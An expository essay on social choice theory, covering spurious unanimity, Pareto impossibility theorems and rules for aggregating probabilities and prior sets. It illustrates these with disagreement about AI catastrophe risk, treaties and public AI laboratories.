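Everyone wants the laboratory, so by the Pareto principle society must want it too. But society values the laboratory at 0.5, whether it slows or speeds up development, and values doing without it at 0.6. The two halves both want the laboratory only because they disagree about whether it would slow development. If they shared a probability *q* that it would, the laboratory would be worth *q* to one half and 1 − *q* to the other, and these can't both be above 0.6.

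Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term spurious unanimity for this pattern, in which people agree on what to do but not on the reasons. His example, from 1997, is a bridge from a poor country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and ideas, and hope these will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge once everyone agrees, but Mongin thinks this agreement gives it no reason to do so.

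Mongin argues that anyone who ranks policies on society's behalf needs a reason for the ranking. A bare preference isn't a reason, since it may express only a taste or overlook important consequences. If the observer has only people's preferences and reasons to go on, and the reasons conflict, he has no ground for endorsing the conclusion or, as Mongin acknowledges, for rejecting it. The case against the laboratory comes from society's own utilities. Once society considers slower and faster development equally good, it can judge both worse than having no laboratory without using any probabilities.

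*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) similarly distinguishes between trades motivated by different tastes and trades motivated by incompatible beliefs. We usually approve of trades based on taste, because tastes can't be wrong, but when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken.

A strict subjectivist could reply that Savage's probabilities are only weights that describe a person's choices, so no probability can be mistaken and overruling a unanimous choice is paternalism. This reply seems weak in the laboratory case, because the two halves are forecasting the same observable event, and one of them will have assigned a probability of only 20% to what happens.

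The disagreement about facts needn't be large. Suppose Ann puts the chance of an international AI treaty at 10% and Bob puts it at 11%. Take a machine with a known 44% chance of showing a green light, and let *E* be the event that the treaty comes into force or the light is green. Ann's probability for *E* is 49.6% and Bob's is about 50.2%. If Bob prefers outcome *x* and Ann prefers *y*, both would rather have "*x* if *E*, *y* otherwise" than the reverse. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any difference between two people's probabilities produces infinitely many such cases, as long as the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

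### The impossibility theorems

Society could uphold the vote on the laboratory by favouring one side. If the cautious half gets 70% of the weight and society also adopts its 80% forecast, the laboratory is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which is more than 0.6. But favouring one side will cause problems with other choices.

To see why, suppose Ann now gives the treaty a 30% chance and Bob gives it 60%. A new research centre in Ann's region would matter only to her, and one in Bob's region would matter only to him. Society faces two separate choices.

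- It can build Ann's centre if the treaty comes into force, or hold a lottery with a known 45% chance of building it. Ann prefers the lottery and Bob is indifferent. Strict Pareto requires society to prefer the lottery, so its probability for the treaty must be below 45%.
- It can make Bob's centre depend on the treaty, or hold a lottery with a known 45% chance of building that one. Bob prefers the treaty and Ann is indifferent, so society's probability must be above 45%.

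No single probability satisfies both requirements. If society only has to follow strict preferences that everyone shares, it can avoid this conflict by giving Ann or Bob no weight. The conflict remains if both have weight, because we can add a tiny benefit for the indifferent person to each preferred option, and then both people strictly prefer it.

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an early theorem of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979). They assumed that a group forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its utilities only from their utilities. They also required the group to adopt its members' belief if they all hold the same one, and to make Pareto optimal choices whether or not they agree. They proved that only dictatorial ways of forming the group's beliefs meet these conditions.

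Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for every combination of views a group's members might hold. Mongin's 1995 and 1998 theorems apply even to a single given set of preferences. The 1995 version assumes that the individuals and society all satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the individuals' tastes and beliefs differ enough. If society follows unanimous strict preferences, either its probabilities or its utilities must match one person's, which is a form of dictatorship. If the Pareto principle also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no social preference satisfies all the conditions.

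Chambers and Hayashi (2006) argue in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* that two of Savage's axioms, P3 and P4, are each incompatible with the strong Pareto principle, which combines Pareto indifference and strict Pareto. P4 requires that the prize not affect which event you would rather bet on. In the example, society violates P4 because it must follow Ann and bet against the treaty when the prize is her centre, since she gives the treaty a 30% probability, but must follow Bob and bet on the treaty when the prize is his centre.

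P3 requires that if one outcome is better than another, it is also better within any event that could happen. Suppose Ann prefers a moratorium to a release by one unit, and Bob prefers the release by one unit. With equal weights, society is indifferent between the two. But suppose society adds up Ann's and Bob's valuations of whole policies, and Ann gives the treaty a 0.3 probability of coming into force while Bob gives it 0.6. Switching from release to moratorium only if the treaty comes into force then gains 0.3 units from Ann and loses 0.6 from Bob. Switching only if the treaty fails to come into force gains 0.7 and loses 0.4. So society favours the release if the treaty comes into force and the moratorium if it doesn't. Chambers and Hayashi also characterise societies that satisfy Pareto indifference by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state in this way.

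Spurious unanimity explains what is wrong with the vote on the laboratory, but it does not apply to the research centres. Bob has no stake in Ann's centre, so their disagreement about the treaty does not cancel out a conflict between their interests. Someone who dismisses the Pareto principle because of cases like the laboratory still has to explain why society should overrule Ann on a matter that affects only her. Perhaps society has better evidence about the treaty, but then its probability must come from something other than Ann's and Bob's opinions.

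Even agreement about a probability can mislead. Mongin describes an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball, return it, and keep its colour secret. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person drew white too. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both drew white and the total is certainly even, but averaging their answers would still give 10%. Two AI laboratories that keep their safety tests secret could mislead a regulator in the same way. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other drew.

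### When people leave options unranked

The research centres forced society to use two different probabilities because Ann and Bob each had exactly one. If they have prior sets instead, and leave a pair of acts unranked whenever the distributions in their set disagree, they may have a probability in common. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, study this case. Everyone has Bewley preferences, and so does society, though any of them may have a prior set with only one member. Given the diversity condition, society respects all unanimous preferences if and only if

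*u*₀ = θ₁*u*₁ + … + θₙ*u*ₙ + γ, and *C*₀ lies inside *Cᵢ* for every person *i* with θ*ᵢ* > 0.

Here *u*₀ and *C*₀ are society's utility function and prior set, and the weights θ are nonnegative, with at least one positive. The first part is Harsanyi's weighted sum. The second part means that society may use only distributions that everyone with positive weight considers plausible. In Danan and colleagues' example, the French government thinks the probability of severe global warming under some policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. A European authority that gives both governments positive weight may use only probabilities between 40% and 50%.

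One direction of the proof is short. If Ann and Bob both rank act *f* at least as high as *g*, then *f* has at least as high an expected utility for each of them under every distribution they share, and so at least as high a weighted sum of their expected utilities. The research centres example illustrates the other direction. When an act matters only to Ann, society has to follow her preference, and it can't do so reliably if it uses a probability outside her range.

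Now let *p* be the probability that people lose control of AI. (For the bets below, the loss of control has to be serious but survivable, so that somebody can collect.)

| Ann's range for *p* | Bob's range for *p* | What society may use if both count |
|---|---|---|
| 5–30% | 20–50% | Any range or single figure within 20–30% |
| 5–20% | 20–50% | Exactly 20% |
| Exactly 25% | 20–50% | Exactly 25% |
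| 5–10% | 20–50% | Nothing, so it must ignore Ann or Bob |

In the last row, there is a bet that both Ann and Bob want. If control holds, Bob's region gives Ann's region something that raises her utility by 0.03 and lowers his by the same amount. If control fails, Ann's region gives Bob's region something worth 0.17. Ann's expected gain is smallest at her highest estimate of the probability of failure, 10%, where it is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01. Bob's is smallest at his lowest estimate, 20%, where it is 0.2 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.01. So each has an expected gain of at least 0.01 under every distribution they consider plausible.

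A society that weights Ann and Bob equally gains nothing from the bet, because one region's gain is always the other's loss. If running the bet takes 0.005 from each of them, Ann and Bob still want it, but society is worse off whether or not control fails, so it rejects the bet whatever set of priors it uses. Changing the weights doesn't help unless one of them gets zero weight, because we can scale up one person's gains and losses until the weighted changes cancel again.

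If the ranges overlap, no such bet exists. At any probability they share, Ann's expected gain is exactly Bob's expected loss.

When every individual has a single probability, the theorem gives the earlier impossibility again. Danan and colleagues prove that a society that respects these individuals' unanimous preferences must also have a single probability, and that if the individuals' probabilities all differ, it must copy one person's preferences. Society therefore can't respect everyone's probabilities by leaving more acts unranked.

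The theorem is good news for people whose evidence is incomplete but consistent. For instance, they may have seen different data that a single model could explain, or they may share a model that none of them fully trusts. Danan and colleagues mention both as natural sources of overlapping beliefs.

However, the rule gives confident people a great deal of influence. In the table's third row, Ann is certain that *p* is 25%, and society has to be certain too, even though Bob considers anything from 20% to 50% plausible. Adding a citizen can shrink the set of probabilities that society may use, but never enlarge it. If people knew that their reported ranges would determine society's, they would have an incentive to report narrow ones.

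A person who can't be reconciled with the others loses her say about probabilities and also gets no weight in the utility function. Suppose society drops a woman in the last row because she puts *p* at 5–10%. It then also ignores how much she values the status quo, or whether her region gets the new jobs, which seems a harsh penalty for an unusual forecast.

### When the views are similar but not equal

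A prior set treats every distribution inside it alike and ignores everything outside. Most people probably think in finer grades than that. Ann might consider 10% the most plausible figure for *p*, 15% a bit less so, and 50% a stretch. Nakamura studies preferences of this kind, which combine Bewley's model with the penalties of variational preferences. A person ranks *f* at least as high as *g* if and only if

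E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*P*) ≥ E*ₚ*[*u*(*g*)] for every distribution *P*.

Here the penalty *c*(*P*) works as a tolerance. It is zero for the distributions she finds most plausible, but she can still rank *f* at least as high as *g* if *f* does slightly worse under a far-fetched distribution.

Nakamura proves that if society also has such preferences and respects unanimity, and the diversity condition holds, then society's utility function is again a weighted sum. Society's penalty for any distribution must be at least as large as each person's penalty multiplied by that person's weight. Society's penalty must be zero for at least one distribution, so everyone with positive weight must also assign that distribution zero penalty. Everyone can therefore have positive weight only if at least one distribution is among the most plausible for every person.

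Suppose Ann's penalty is (*p* − 0.10)² and Bob's is (*p* − 0.11)². Both take every probability from 0% to 100% seriously to some degree, and their most plausible figures differ by one percentage point. With equal weights, society's penalty must be at least half the larger of theirs. That bound is lowest at *p* = 10.5%, where it is 0.0000125. A penalty has to be zero at some probability, and this one can't be, so society must ignore Ann or Bob.

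The positive minimum would make society's judgements inconsistent. If the penalty were at least 0.0000125 everywhere, society would rank an act at least as high as a second act that was better by 0.00001 in every state.

The theorem is exact, so it doesn't measure how badly a society would have to treat Ann and Bob if it kept both. In this example, it would hardly have to treat them badly at all. Suppose society uses 10.5%. If Ann and Bob both rank *f* at least as high as *g*, then society's expected utility for *f* can be at most 0.000025 lower than for *g*. This bound is the weighted average of their penalties at 10.5%, and it is small enough that a government could accept it. If Bob's most plausible figure were 50% instead, and society used the midpoint, the same bound would be 0.04, or four percentage points on the scale from catastrophe to abundance.

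Nakamura also finds that much weaker requirements than the full Pareto principle lead to the same result. Society need only respect unanimous rankings of sure outcomes and follow each person's preferences over acts that matter to nobody else. As with the research centres, the problem can therefore arise even when no disagreements cancel out.

Unusually, the preferences in Nakamura's model may be intransitive. Someone may rank *f* at least as high as *g*, and *g* at least as high as *h*, but not *f* at least as high as *h*, because small tolerances add up. Requiring society to be transitive, as those who doubt that it should reason like this might prefer, doesn't avoid the problem. Society then has ordinary Bewley preferences, and Nakamura proves that its prior set can contain only distributions that everyone with positive weight finds most plausible.

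### Should society respect shared doubts?

The Pareto principle applies only when people express a preference. Someone with a wide set of priors often won't, and the principle then leaves society free to rank the acts either way. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that not expressing a preference is informative, as abstaining can be in an election, because a person who declines to endorse an act has some reason for declining. They consider a second principle, that if nobody ranks *f* at least as high as *g*, society mustn't either.

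They illustrate it with two politicians who are considering a reform. The status quo gives both a certain utility of 0. The reform gives the first politician 30 in state 1 and −70 in state 2, and it gives the second politician −70 in state 1 and 30 in state 2. Both think the probability of state 1 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Probability of the first state | First politician | Second politician | Society, with equal weights |
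|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Neither politician ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform, because the reform is better for the first if the probability is 0.8 and better for the second if it is 0.2. Under the new principle, society therefore must not rank the status quo at least as high either. But the reform gives society −20 in both states, so the status quo is better whatever the probability.

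The politicians have the same prior set but rely on different members of it, much as Ada and Ben did under maxmin. Kurata and Nakamura therefore treat this case too as spurious unanimity. Mongin suspected in 1997 that similar cases would arise outside expected-utility theory but didn't pursue the idea.

A narrower range only requires different payoffs. Suppose both politicians put the probability of their good state between 0.49 and 0.51, and the reform gives each of them 100 in that state and −102 in their bad one. At the favourable end of the range, the reform is worth 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 102 = 1.02 to each, while society loses 1 in both states.

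Kurata and Nakamura prove the general result that, under the diversity condition, a society that follows the new principle can give weight to several people only if they all have the same single probability. Otherwise one person's tastes decide everything, and society's prior set must contain that person's whole set. If society also follows the ordinary Pareto principle, the two sets must be equal, because the ordinary principle keeps society's set inside the individual sets while the new one forces it to be at least as large as they are.

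This theorem seems less troubling than the earlier ones because its premise is easier to give up. The politicians haven't ruled out the reform, but neither prefers it, so a society that ranks the status quo higher overrides nobody's preference. The result also depends on uncertainty about states of the world. In Kurata and Nakamura (2026), *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, people know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes, and the same principle is compatible with a weighted sum for every combination of tastes they consider.

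### Ambiguity-averse traders and bets

Economists found the same dividing line between overlapping and disjoint prior sets in markets. Nakamura describes two results, one by Billot, Chateauneuf, Gilboa and Tallon in 2000 and one by Kajii and Ui in 2009, about traders with maxmin or Bewley preferences. The total amount to be divided is the same in every state, so every trader can have an income that doesn't depend on the state. If they all start with such incomes, a bet that would make all of them better off exists if and only if no distribution is plausible to everyone.

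The same logic applies to the bet between Ann's and Bob's regions, which could both gain only because their ranges did not overlap. In 2008, Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki extended the market result to traders with variational preferences. Those traders can reach a Pareto optimal division without betting if and only if they share a most plausible distribution. Nakamura's condition for counting everyone is the same, though he notes that the proofs are unrelated.

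The parallel doesn't make maxmin preferences any easier to combine. Two maxmin people with a common prior set won't bet against each other if both start from certainty, but Ada and Ben's policy already favoured Ada in one state and Ben in the other, so both could gain by removing that exposure. People with Bewley preferences won't bet against each other if they share a distribution, whatever their starting point, because they accept an exchange only if it is better under every distribution they consider.

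### How wide would the published ranges have to be?

When only one probability is in dispute, everyone's ranges overlap exactly when the highest lower bound does not exceed the lowest upper bound. If Geoffrey Hinton's reported 10–20% and Dario Amodei's 10–25% really are prior sets for the same event, they overlap from 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun's "below 0.01%" overlaps with neither. A society with Bewley preferences that wanted to respect unanimity would have to ignore either LeCun or both of the others.

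A single survey figure doesn't show the range of probabilities that a person finds plausible. A sceptic and a worried expert who match the adversarial collaboration's medians, 0.12% and 20%, are compatible if the sceptic finds anything up to 3% plausible and the expert anything down to 2%. Even at 2%, the sceptic would have to take seriously a figure about 17 times her own estimate, and the expert a figure one tenth of his. That isn't absurd given how little evidence there is, although discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

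A population is much harder to reconcile than two people, because a single outlier can leave no distribution that everyone considers plausible. If one respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey meant exactly 0% and another exactly 100%, no distribution could satisfy both. Some answers of 0% or 100% are surely rounded or careless. To find out, a survey would have to specify the same event and the same policy for everyone and ask each person for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider plausible.

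Even overlapping ranges for the probability of catastrophe wouldn't be enough if other uncertainties affect the decision. People would need to share an entire distribution over the states that matter, including how fast AI will progress and what other countries will do. Suppose there are three possibilities: control holds, control fails slowly, or control fails suddenly. One person rules out the first, another rules out the second, and a third rules out the third. Any two of them can agree on the possibility that neither rules out, but no distribution is acceptable to all three.

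If plausibility comes in degrees, people must share a most plausible distribution, and overlap alone isn't enough. Survey answers may be better evidence of what people find most plausible than of how wide their ranges are, because someone who has to give one number will often give the one that seems most plausible. If so, a sceptic who answers 0.12% and a worried expert who answers 20% fail Nakamura's condition, however wide their ranges are.

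## What rules are possible if only some unanimous preferences bind society?

A society that follows every unanimous preference has to ignore some of its members unless they share a plausible probability, and Nakamura's theorem shows that it may have to do so even when their views are very similar. Several economists therefore keep Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities but let society disregard unanimity that might be spurious. Some count agreement only when people share the relevant probabilities, and others only when people share the relevant tastes. These restrictions lead to different rules for what society may believe about the probability of catastrophe.

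### Agreement between people who share the probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Their Pareto condition applies only to acts that depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The gentlemen disagree about who will win, so their shared preference for the duel doesn't bind society. If society and all its members satisfy Savage's axioms, this condition implies that society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

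Suppose AI could escape control slowly or suddenly, and that people would survive either. Ann gives slow escape a probability of 3% and sudden escape 6%, while Bob gives them 6% and 3%. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all others in this section without a named source.) Both put the total at 9%, so they are indifferent between a bet that pays a prize if AI escapes and a known 9% chance of the same prize. Society must then put the total at 9% too, as every weighted average of their probabilities does. If society instead took geometric averages and rescaled them to add up to 100%, its total would be about 8.5%. It would then prefer a known 8.8% chance of the prize to the bet, although Ann and Bob both prefer the bet. Savage's framework contains very many events on whose probability people agree, and together they rule out everything except weighted averages.

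However, the result of averaging depends on whether society averages before or after learning new evidence. Suppose Ann puts *p*, the probability that control fails, at 5% and Bob puts it at 50%. They then see a warning sign that is twice as likely if control will fail. Ann moves to 9.5% and Bob to 66.7%, which average 38.1%. If society instead averages their original probabilities to get 27.5% and then updates on the sign, it ends up at 43.1%. Geometric averaging would give the same answer in either order, but it fails the test with the 9% total.

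*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises another problem. The condition can bind society to preferences that everyone would give up after pooling their private information. For example, suppose Ann's laboratory has ruled out a sudden failure, and she thinks control is equally likely to hold or to fail slowly. Bob's laboratory has ruled out a slow failure, and he thinks control is equally likely to hold or to fail suddenly. Both give control a 50% chance of holding, so society must do the same. But together they have ruled out both kinds of failure, so pooling their information would make both certain that control will hold. A planner who knows their probabilities well enough to apply the condition can see what each has ruled out, so she could pool the information herself.

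The condition fails if people are ambiguity averse, because people with the same beliefs may still use different probabilities to evaluate a policy. Ada and Ben share a set of priors but evaluate their policy *g* by different members of it. Unanimity and statewise dominance therefore conflict again if the condition covers all shared beliefs.

We could require society to follow unanimous preferences only when they depend on events to which everyone assigns the same single probability. This would avoid the conflict, but the only such events might be spins of a roulette wheel and the results of similar devices. Society could then work out from these preferences how to value outcomes, but it would learn little about how to treat the probability of losing control of AI.

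### A cautious society of people who are not ambiguity averse

Instead of averaging people's probabilities, society can treat their disagreement as a reason for caution. In a 2016 theorem by Alon and Gayer, every individual has a single probability for each event and maximises expected utility, but society uses maxmin. Li (2022), in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, restates the theorem's two conditions:

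- Lottery Pareto: Suppose everyone agrees that certain events are equally likely, like the faces of a fair die. If everyone strictly prefers one act to another, and both depend only on such events, so must society.
- Likelihood Pareto: Take a prize that everyone wants. If everyone would at least as soon bet on event *E* as on event *F* to win it, society must rank the bet on *E* at least as high.

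Alon and Gayer prove that these conditions hold exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its prior set contains only weighted averages of individual probabilities. Suppose Ann gives an international AI treaty a 30% chance and Bob gives it 60%. Both would rather bet on the treaty than take a known 29% chance of the same prize, so society must too. The same holds for every known chance below 30%, so society's range of probabilities for the treaty can't extend below 30%. By the same reasoning about bets against the treaty, it can't extend above 60%.

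Society could still use only part of that range, or even a single figure. Alon and Gayer rule this out with a condition called Social Ambiguity Avoidance, which says that if even one person would rather bet on an event with an agreed probability than on some other event, society must prefer that bet too. Ann prefers a known 31% chance to a bet on the treaty, so society must too, and its lowest probability for the treaty must be below 31%. The same reasoning with known chances closer to 30% sets the lower end at 30%, and applying it to Bob's bets against the treaty sets the upper end at 60%.

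Li gets the same result from a single condition, the obvious belief-free Pareto criterion. It starts from a set of distributions that society considers reasonable. Society must rank *f* at least as high as *g* if there is some reasonable distribution *Q* such that

E*ₚ*[*uᵢ*(*f*)] ≥ E*_Q*[*uᵢ*(*g*)] for every person *i* and every reasonable distribution *P*.

In other words, each person's worst result from *f* must be at least as good as their result from *g* in one particular scenario. A similar requirement covers strict preferences. Under some technical assumptions, Li proves that a maxmin society satisfies the criterion exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum and its prior set is the whole reasonable set. If the reasonable set consists of all weighted averages of Ann's and Bob's probabilities, society must use the full range from 30% to 60%.

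Alon and Gayer's conditions evaluate each person's utility with that person's own probability, whereas Li pools everyone's probabilities and ignores whose they are. Pooling is a sensible way to treat forecasts as evidence, but it gives outliers a lot of power. Suppose 99 citizens put the treaty's chances at 60% and one puts them at 30%. Society must then prefer a known 31% chance of a prize to a bet on the treaty, even though 99 of its 100 members consider the bet almost twice as good. All 100 are neutral towards ambiguity, so society's caution comes from Li's condition.

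The smooth model gives outliers less power. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, describes a 2021 paper by Stanca in which individuals again maximise expected utility, but society values an act at

*V*₀(*f*) = μ₁φ(E₁[*u*₀(*f*)]) + … + μₙφ(Eₙ[*u*₀(*f*)]).

Here E*ᵢ* uses person *i*'s probabilities, and μ*ᵢ* is the weight society gives those probabilities. If Ann is certain that *p* is 2% and Bob is certain that it is 20%, society faces the same problem Carol did with her two estimates.

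Stanca and Mudekereza both apply such rules to a choice between two medical treatments. The established treatment is worth 2 to society. The new one is worth 1 according to one expert and 4 according to another, and society trusts them equally. Society can give the new treatment to any share of the population. If it averaged the experts' probabilities, everyone would get the new treatment, and if it used maxmin, nobody would. In Stanca's version, φ(*x*) = *x*¹⁻ᵃ/(1 − *a*), where a higher *a* means more caution. Everyone gets the new treatment if *a* is 0.5, about 84% of people do if it is 0.6, and about 56% do if it is 0.9. The experts' opinions don't determine *a*, so society must choose it another way.

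### Agreement between people who share the tastes

In a second theorem, Danan and colleagues again assume that everyone has Bewley preferences, with a set of priors instead of a single probability, but a unanimous preference between two acts binds society only if everyone has the same tastes over all the acts' possible outcomes. Having the same tastes requires more than ranking the outcomes in the same order. Ada and Ben both rank the status quo between catastrophe and abundance, but they value it differently, so their agreement doesn't bind society if the status quo is a possible outcome. It does bind society if the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and abundance.

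Suppose there are at least two outcomes that everyone strictly ranks the same way. Danan and colleagues prove that society respects these restricted agreements if and only if

*u*₀ = θ₁*u*₁ + … + θₙ*u*ₙ + γ, and *C*₀ lies inside conv(*C*₁ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ).

As before, the weights are nonnegative and at least one is positive. The last expression is the convex hull of the individual prior sets, which contains every distribution that someone finds plausible and every weighted average of these distributions.

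Take two groups that disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe if the government develops. The first finds anything from 1% to 5% plausible, and the second anything from 20% to 60%. The hull runs from 1% to 60%. To see why society can't go outside it, suppose society considered 70% plausible. Both groups would rather develop than take a lottery with a known 35% chance of abundance and a 65% chance of catastrophe, because developing gives at least a 40% chance of abundance by all their estimates. If the probability of catastrophe is 70%, developing gives only a 30% chance of abundance, so society wouldn't share their preference.

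However, society may use probabilities inside the hull that neither group finds plausible, such as 10%. If people with the same tastes all prefer one act to another at both 5% and 20%, they also prefer it at every probability in between, because expected utility is linear in probability.

The theorem limits which probabilities society can use, but society could still adopt only one of them, such as a 60% chance of catastrophe. Kurata and Nakamura rule this out by applying their principle about shared doubts to acts whose outcomes everyone values alike. If nobody ranks one such act at least as high as another, society mustn't either. Suppose the first act is a lottery with a known 50% chance of abundance and a 50% chance of catastrophe, and the second is developing. Neither group ranks the lottery at least as high as developing, because even the second group considers an 80% chance of abundance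 plausible. But a society that used only the 60% chance of catastrophe would prefer the lottery.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that their condition again makes society's utility function a weighted sum. They also prove that, whichever plausible distribution we pick from each person, society's set must contain some weighted average of the ones we picked. For the two groups, this means society's range must start no higher than 20% and end no lower than 5%. Society therefore cannot use only 2% or only 60%, but it may use only 12%, or adopt either group's whole range.

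The condition is stricter when people's ranges overlap, because society's set must contain every distribution that all of them find plausible. If everyone has the same prior set and society also follows Danan and colleagues' condition, it must use exactly that set. With only Danan and colleagues' condition, society could act as if it were certain that the probability of catastrophe was 5%, even though all its members consider 5% to 50% plausible.

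People with exactly the same tastes may be very rare, so Kurata and Nakamura also consider a version in which people exchange beliefs. Society must rank *f* at least as high as *g* if every person would, whichever member's plausible beliefs they used. This covers some agreements between people with different tastes, but it places the same limits on society's prior set. The corresponding version of their own condition also gives the same result as before.

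### Getting an average range

Society can get a more definite range by respecting people's complete maxmin rankings instead of only the comparisons on which all their priors agree. This is easiest when everyone has the same tastes, because the impossibility for Ada and Ben doesn't arise and society can average people's valuations. Danan and colleagues say that Crès, Gilboa and Vieille studied this case in 2011 and Nascimento in 2012.

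Under maxmin, the first group values developing at 0.95 and the second at 0.40. With equal weights, society values it at 0.675, which is also its value if *p* is 32.5%. That figure is the average of the two groups' highest estimates. More generally, if *w* is the first group's weight,

*w* min{E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] : *P* in *C*₁} + (1 − *w*) min{E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] : *P* in *C*₂} = min{E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] : *P* in *wC*₁ + (1 − *w*)*C*₂}.

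The set on the right contains every average of one distribution from the first group and one from the second. With equal weights, its lowest probability is (1% + 20%)/2 = 10.5% and its highest is (5% + 60%)/2 = 32.5%.

Society could instead use whichever group's valuation of an act is lower, which is maxmin with the whole hull. Developing would then be worth 0.40. Under one intermediate rule, society would consider any weight from 30% to 70% reasonable for the first group and always use the least favourable one, so its range would run from 6.7% to 43.5%.

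| What society does | What it may use for *p* |
|---|---|
| Follows every unanimous preference and counts both groups | Nothing |
| Follows unanimous preferences only where tastes agree | Any range or single figure within 1–60% |
| Also respects shared doubts where tastes agree | The same, if the range starts no higher than 20% and ends no lower than 5% |
| Averages the groups' maxmin valuations equally | Exactly 10.5–32.5% |
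| Uses the lower maxmin valuation for each act | Exactly 1–60% |

Of the last two rules, only the hull turns disagreement between the groups into ambiguity for society. The average range is 22 percentage points wide, halfway between the first group's 4 points and the second group's 40. The hull is 59 points wide because it also includes the gap between the groups' ranges. If everyone had a single probability, averaging would give society a single probability too, however strongly people disagreed.

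Each rule also has a drawback. The average range leaves out every figure that the first group finds plausible. The hull is very sensitive to outliers. Answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey ran from 0% to 100%, so a hull built from them would include every probability, whereas their equally weighted average is 16.2%.

Society can combine the preferences of people with different tastes by averaging their beliefs and their utilities separately. In 2017, Xiangyu Qu studied this problem when the people and society all use maxmin. According to Mudekereza, one of the paper's conditions requires society to follow unanimous rankings of sure outcomes, and another applies to a restricted class of acts. Danan and colleagues, apparently citing an earlier version of Qu's paper, describe the approach as a stronger form of their own restriction to shared tastes. If Ada and Ben's society averages this way, it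 uses maxmin with the prior set they share. It still ranks *g* above the lottery they both prefer, but their preference no longer binds it because their tastes differ.

### Can society choose its beliefs by their results?

Mudekereza considers a planner who suspects that all the citizens' probabilities are wrong, and gives the disagreement among experts about AI as an example. She values an act at

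*V*₀(*f*) = min over all *P* of { E*ₚ*[*u*₀(*f*)] + λ min over *Q* in *C*₀ of *R*(*P*, *Q*) },

where *R* is relative entropy. This is a variational preference whose penalty depends on how far a distribution is from the nearest one in her prior set. A smaller λ means that she worries more about mistakes.

If she follows Danan and colleagues' second theorem, she may use any prior set inside the hull. Mudekereza assumes that she picks the set that gives the highest welfare under the best available policy, and concludes that she will use a single distribution belonging to one citizen. A larger set can never raise *V*₀, because the minimum is then taken over more distributions. An average of two distributions also cannot give an act a higher value than both of them do.

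This result depends heavily on how the planner chooses her beliefs. If she picks from the hull of the two groups' beliefs and developing is the only risky policy, no belief gives her higher welfare than a 1% probability of catastrophe, the most optimistic figure available. Someone who worries about mistakes has little reason to adopt a belief because it makes her prospects look good. The theorem therefore seems to be more an argument against choosing beliefs this way than against combining them.

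Mudekereza also shows that if the planner has to use the whole hull, she values every act as if she had considered only the citizens' own distributions. The same is true of maxmin, because the worst case is always a distribution that some citizen finds plausible. So in the two groups' hull, the figures between 5% and 20% never affect a maxmin society's decision.

The same paper has a possibility result under full unanimity, which lets society use only distributions that everyone finds plausible. Each person has a best estimate and accepts every distribution within a certain distance of it. If this distance is the same for everyone and just large enough for their sets to overlap, the sets share exactly one distribution, a weighted average of the best estimates. For best estimates of 2% and 20%, with relative entropy as the distance, the shared distribution puts the probability of catastrophe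 at about 9.7%. However, the distance would be exactly the right size only by coincidence. If it were smaller, there would be no shared distribution, and if it were larger, there would be a whole range of them.

### Criteria based on betting

The no-betting criterion of Gilboa and colleagues allows society to reject a trade that people want only because their beliefs are incompatible. In Li's restatement, *f* dominates *g* if everyone with a stake in the choice strictly prefers *f*, and they would all do so under at least one shared probability distribution. Nobody has to believe that distribution. The public AI laboratory fails this test because no shared probability could make both halves of the country want it.

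But the criterion doesn't resolve the conflict over the research centres. Only Ann has a stake in how society decides whether to build the centre in her region, and her 30% probability for the treaty explains her preference. Her preference for the lottery therefore passes the test, and so does Bob's preference for making his region's centre depend on the treaty. Society would again need a probability for the treaty below 45% for one decision and above 45% for the other. The criterion can test particular trades, but a society that needs its own probabilities has to restrict the Pareto principle further.

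The unanimity criterion that Gayer and colleagues proposed in 2014 does this by requiring *f* to be better for everyone with a stake under every citizen's beliefs. Ann would reverse her preference if she used Bob's 60%, so that preference no longer binds society. Danan and colleagues show that for Bewley preferences, a version of this criterion places the same limits on society as their restriction to shared tastes.

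Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's belief-neutral criterion, also from 2014, can give society a reason to condemn a trade. It assumes that psychological biases may have distorted people's beliefs and that society doesn't know the correct ones. An act is inefficient if, under every distribution in the hull, some other act would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody. The better act may depend on the distribution.

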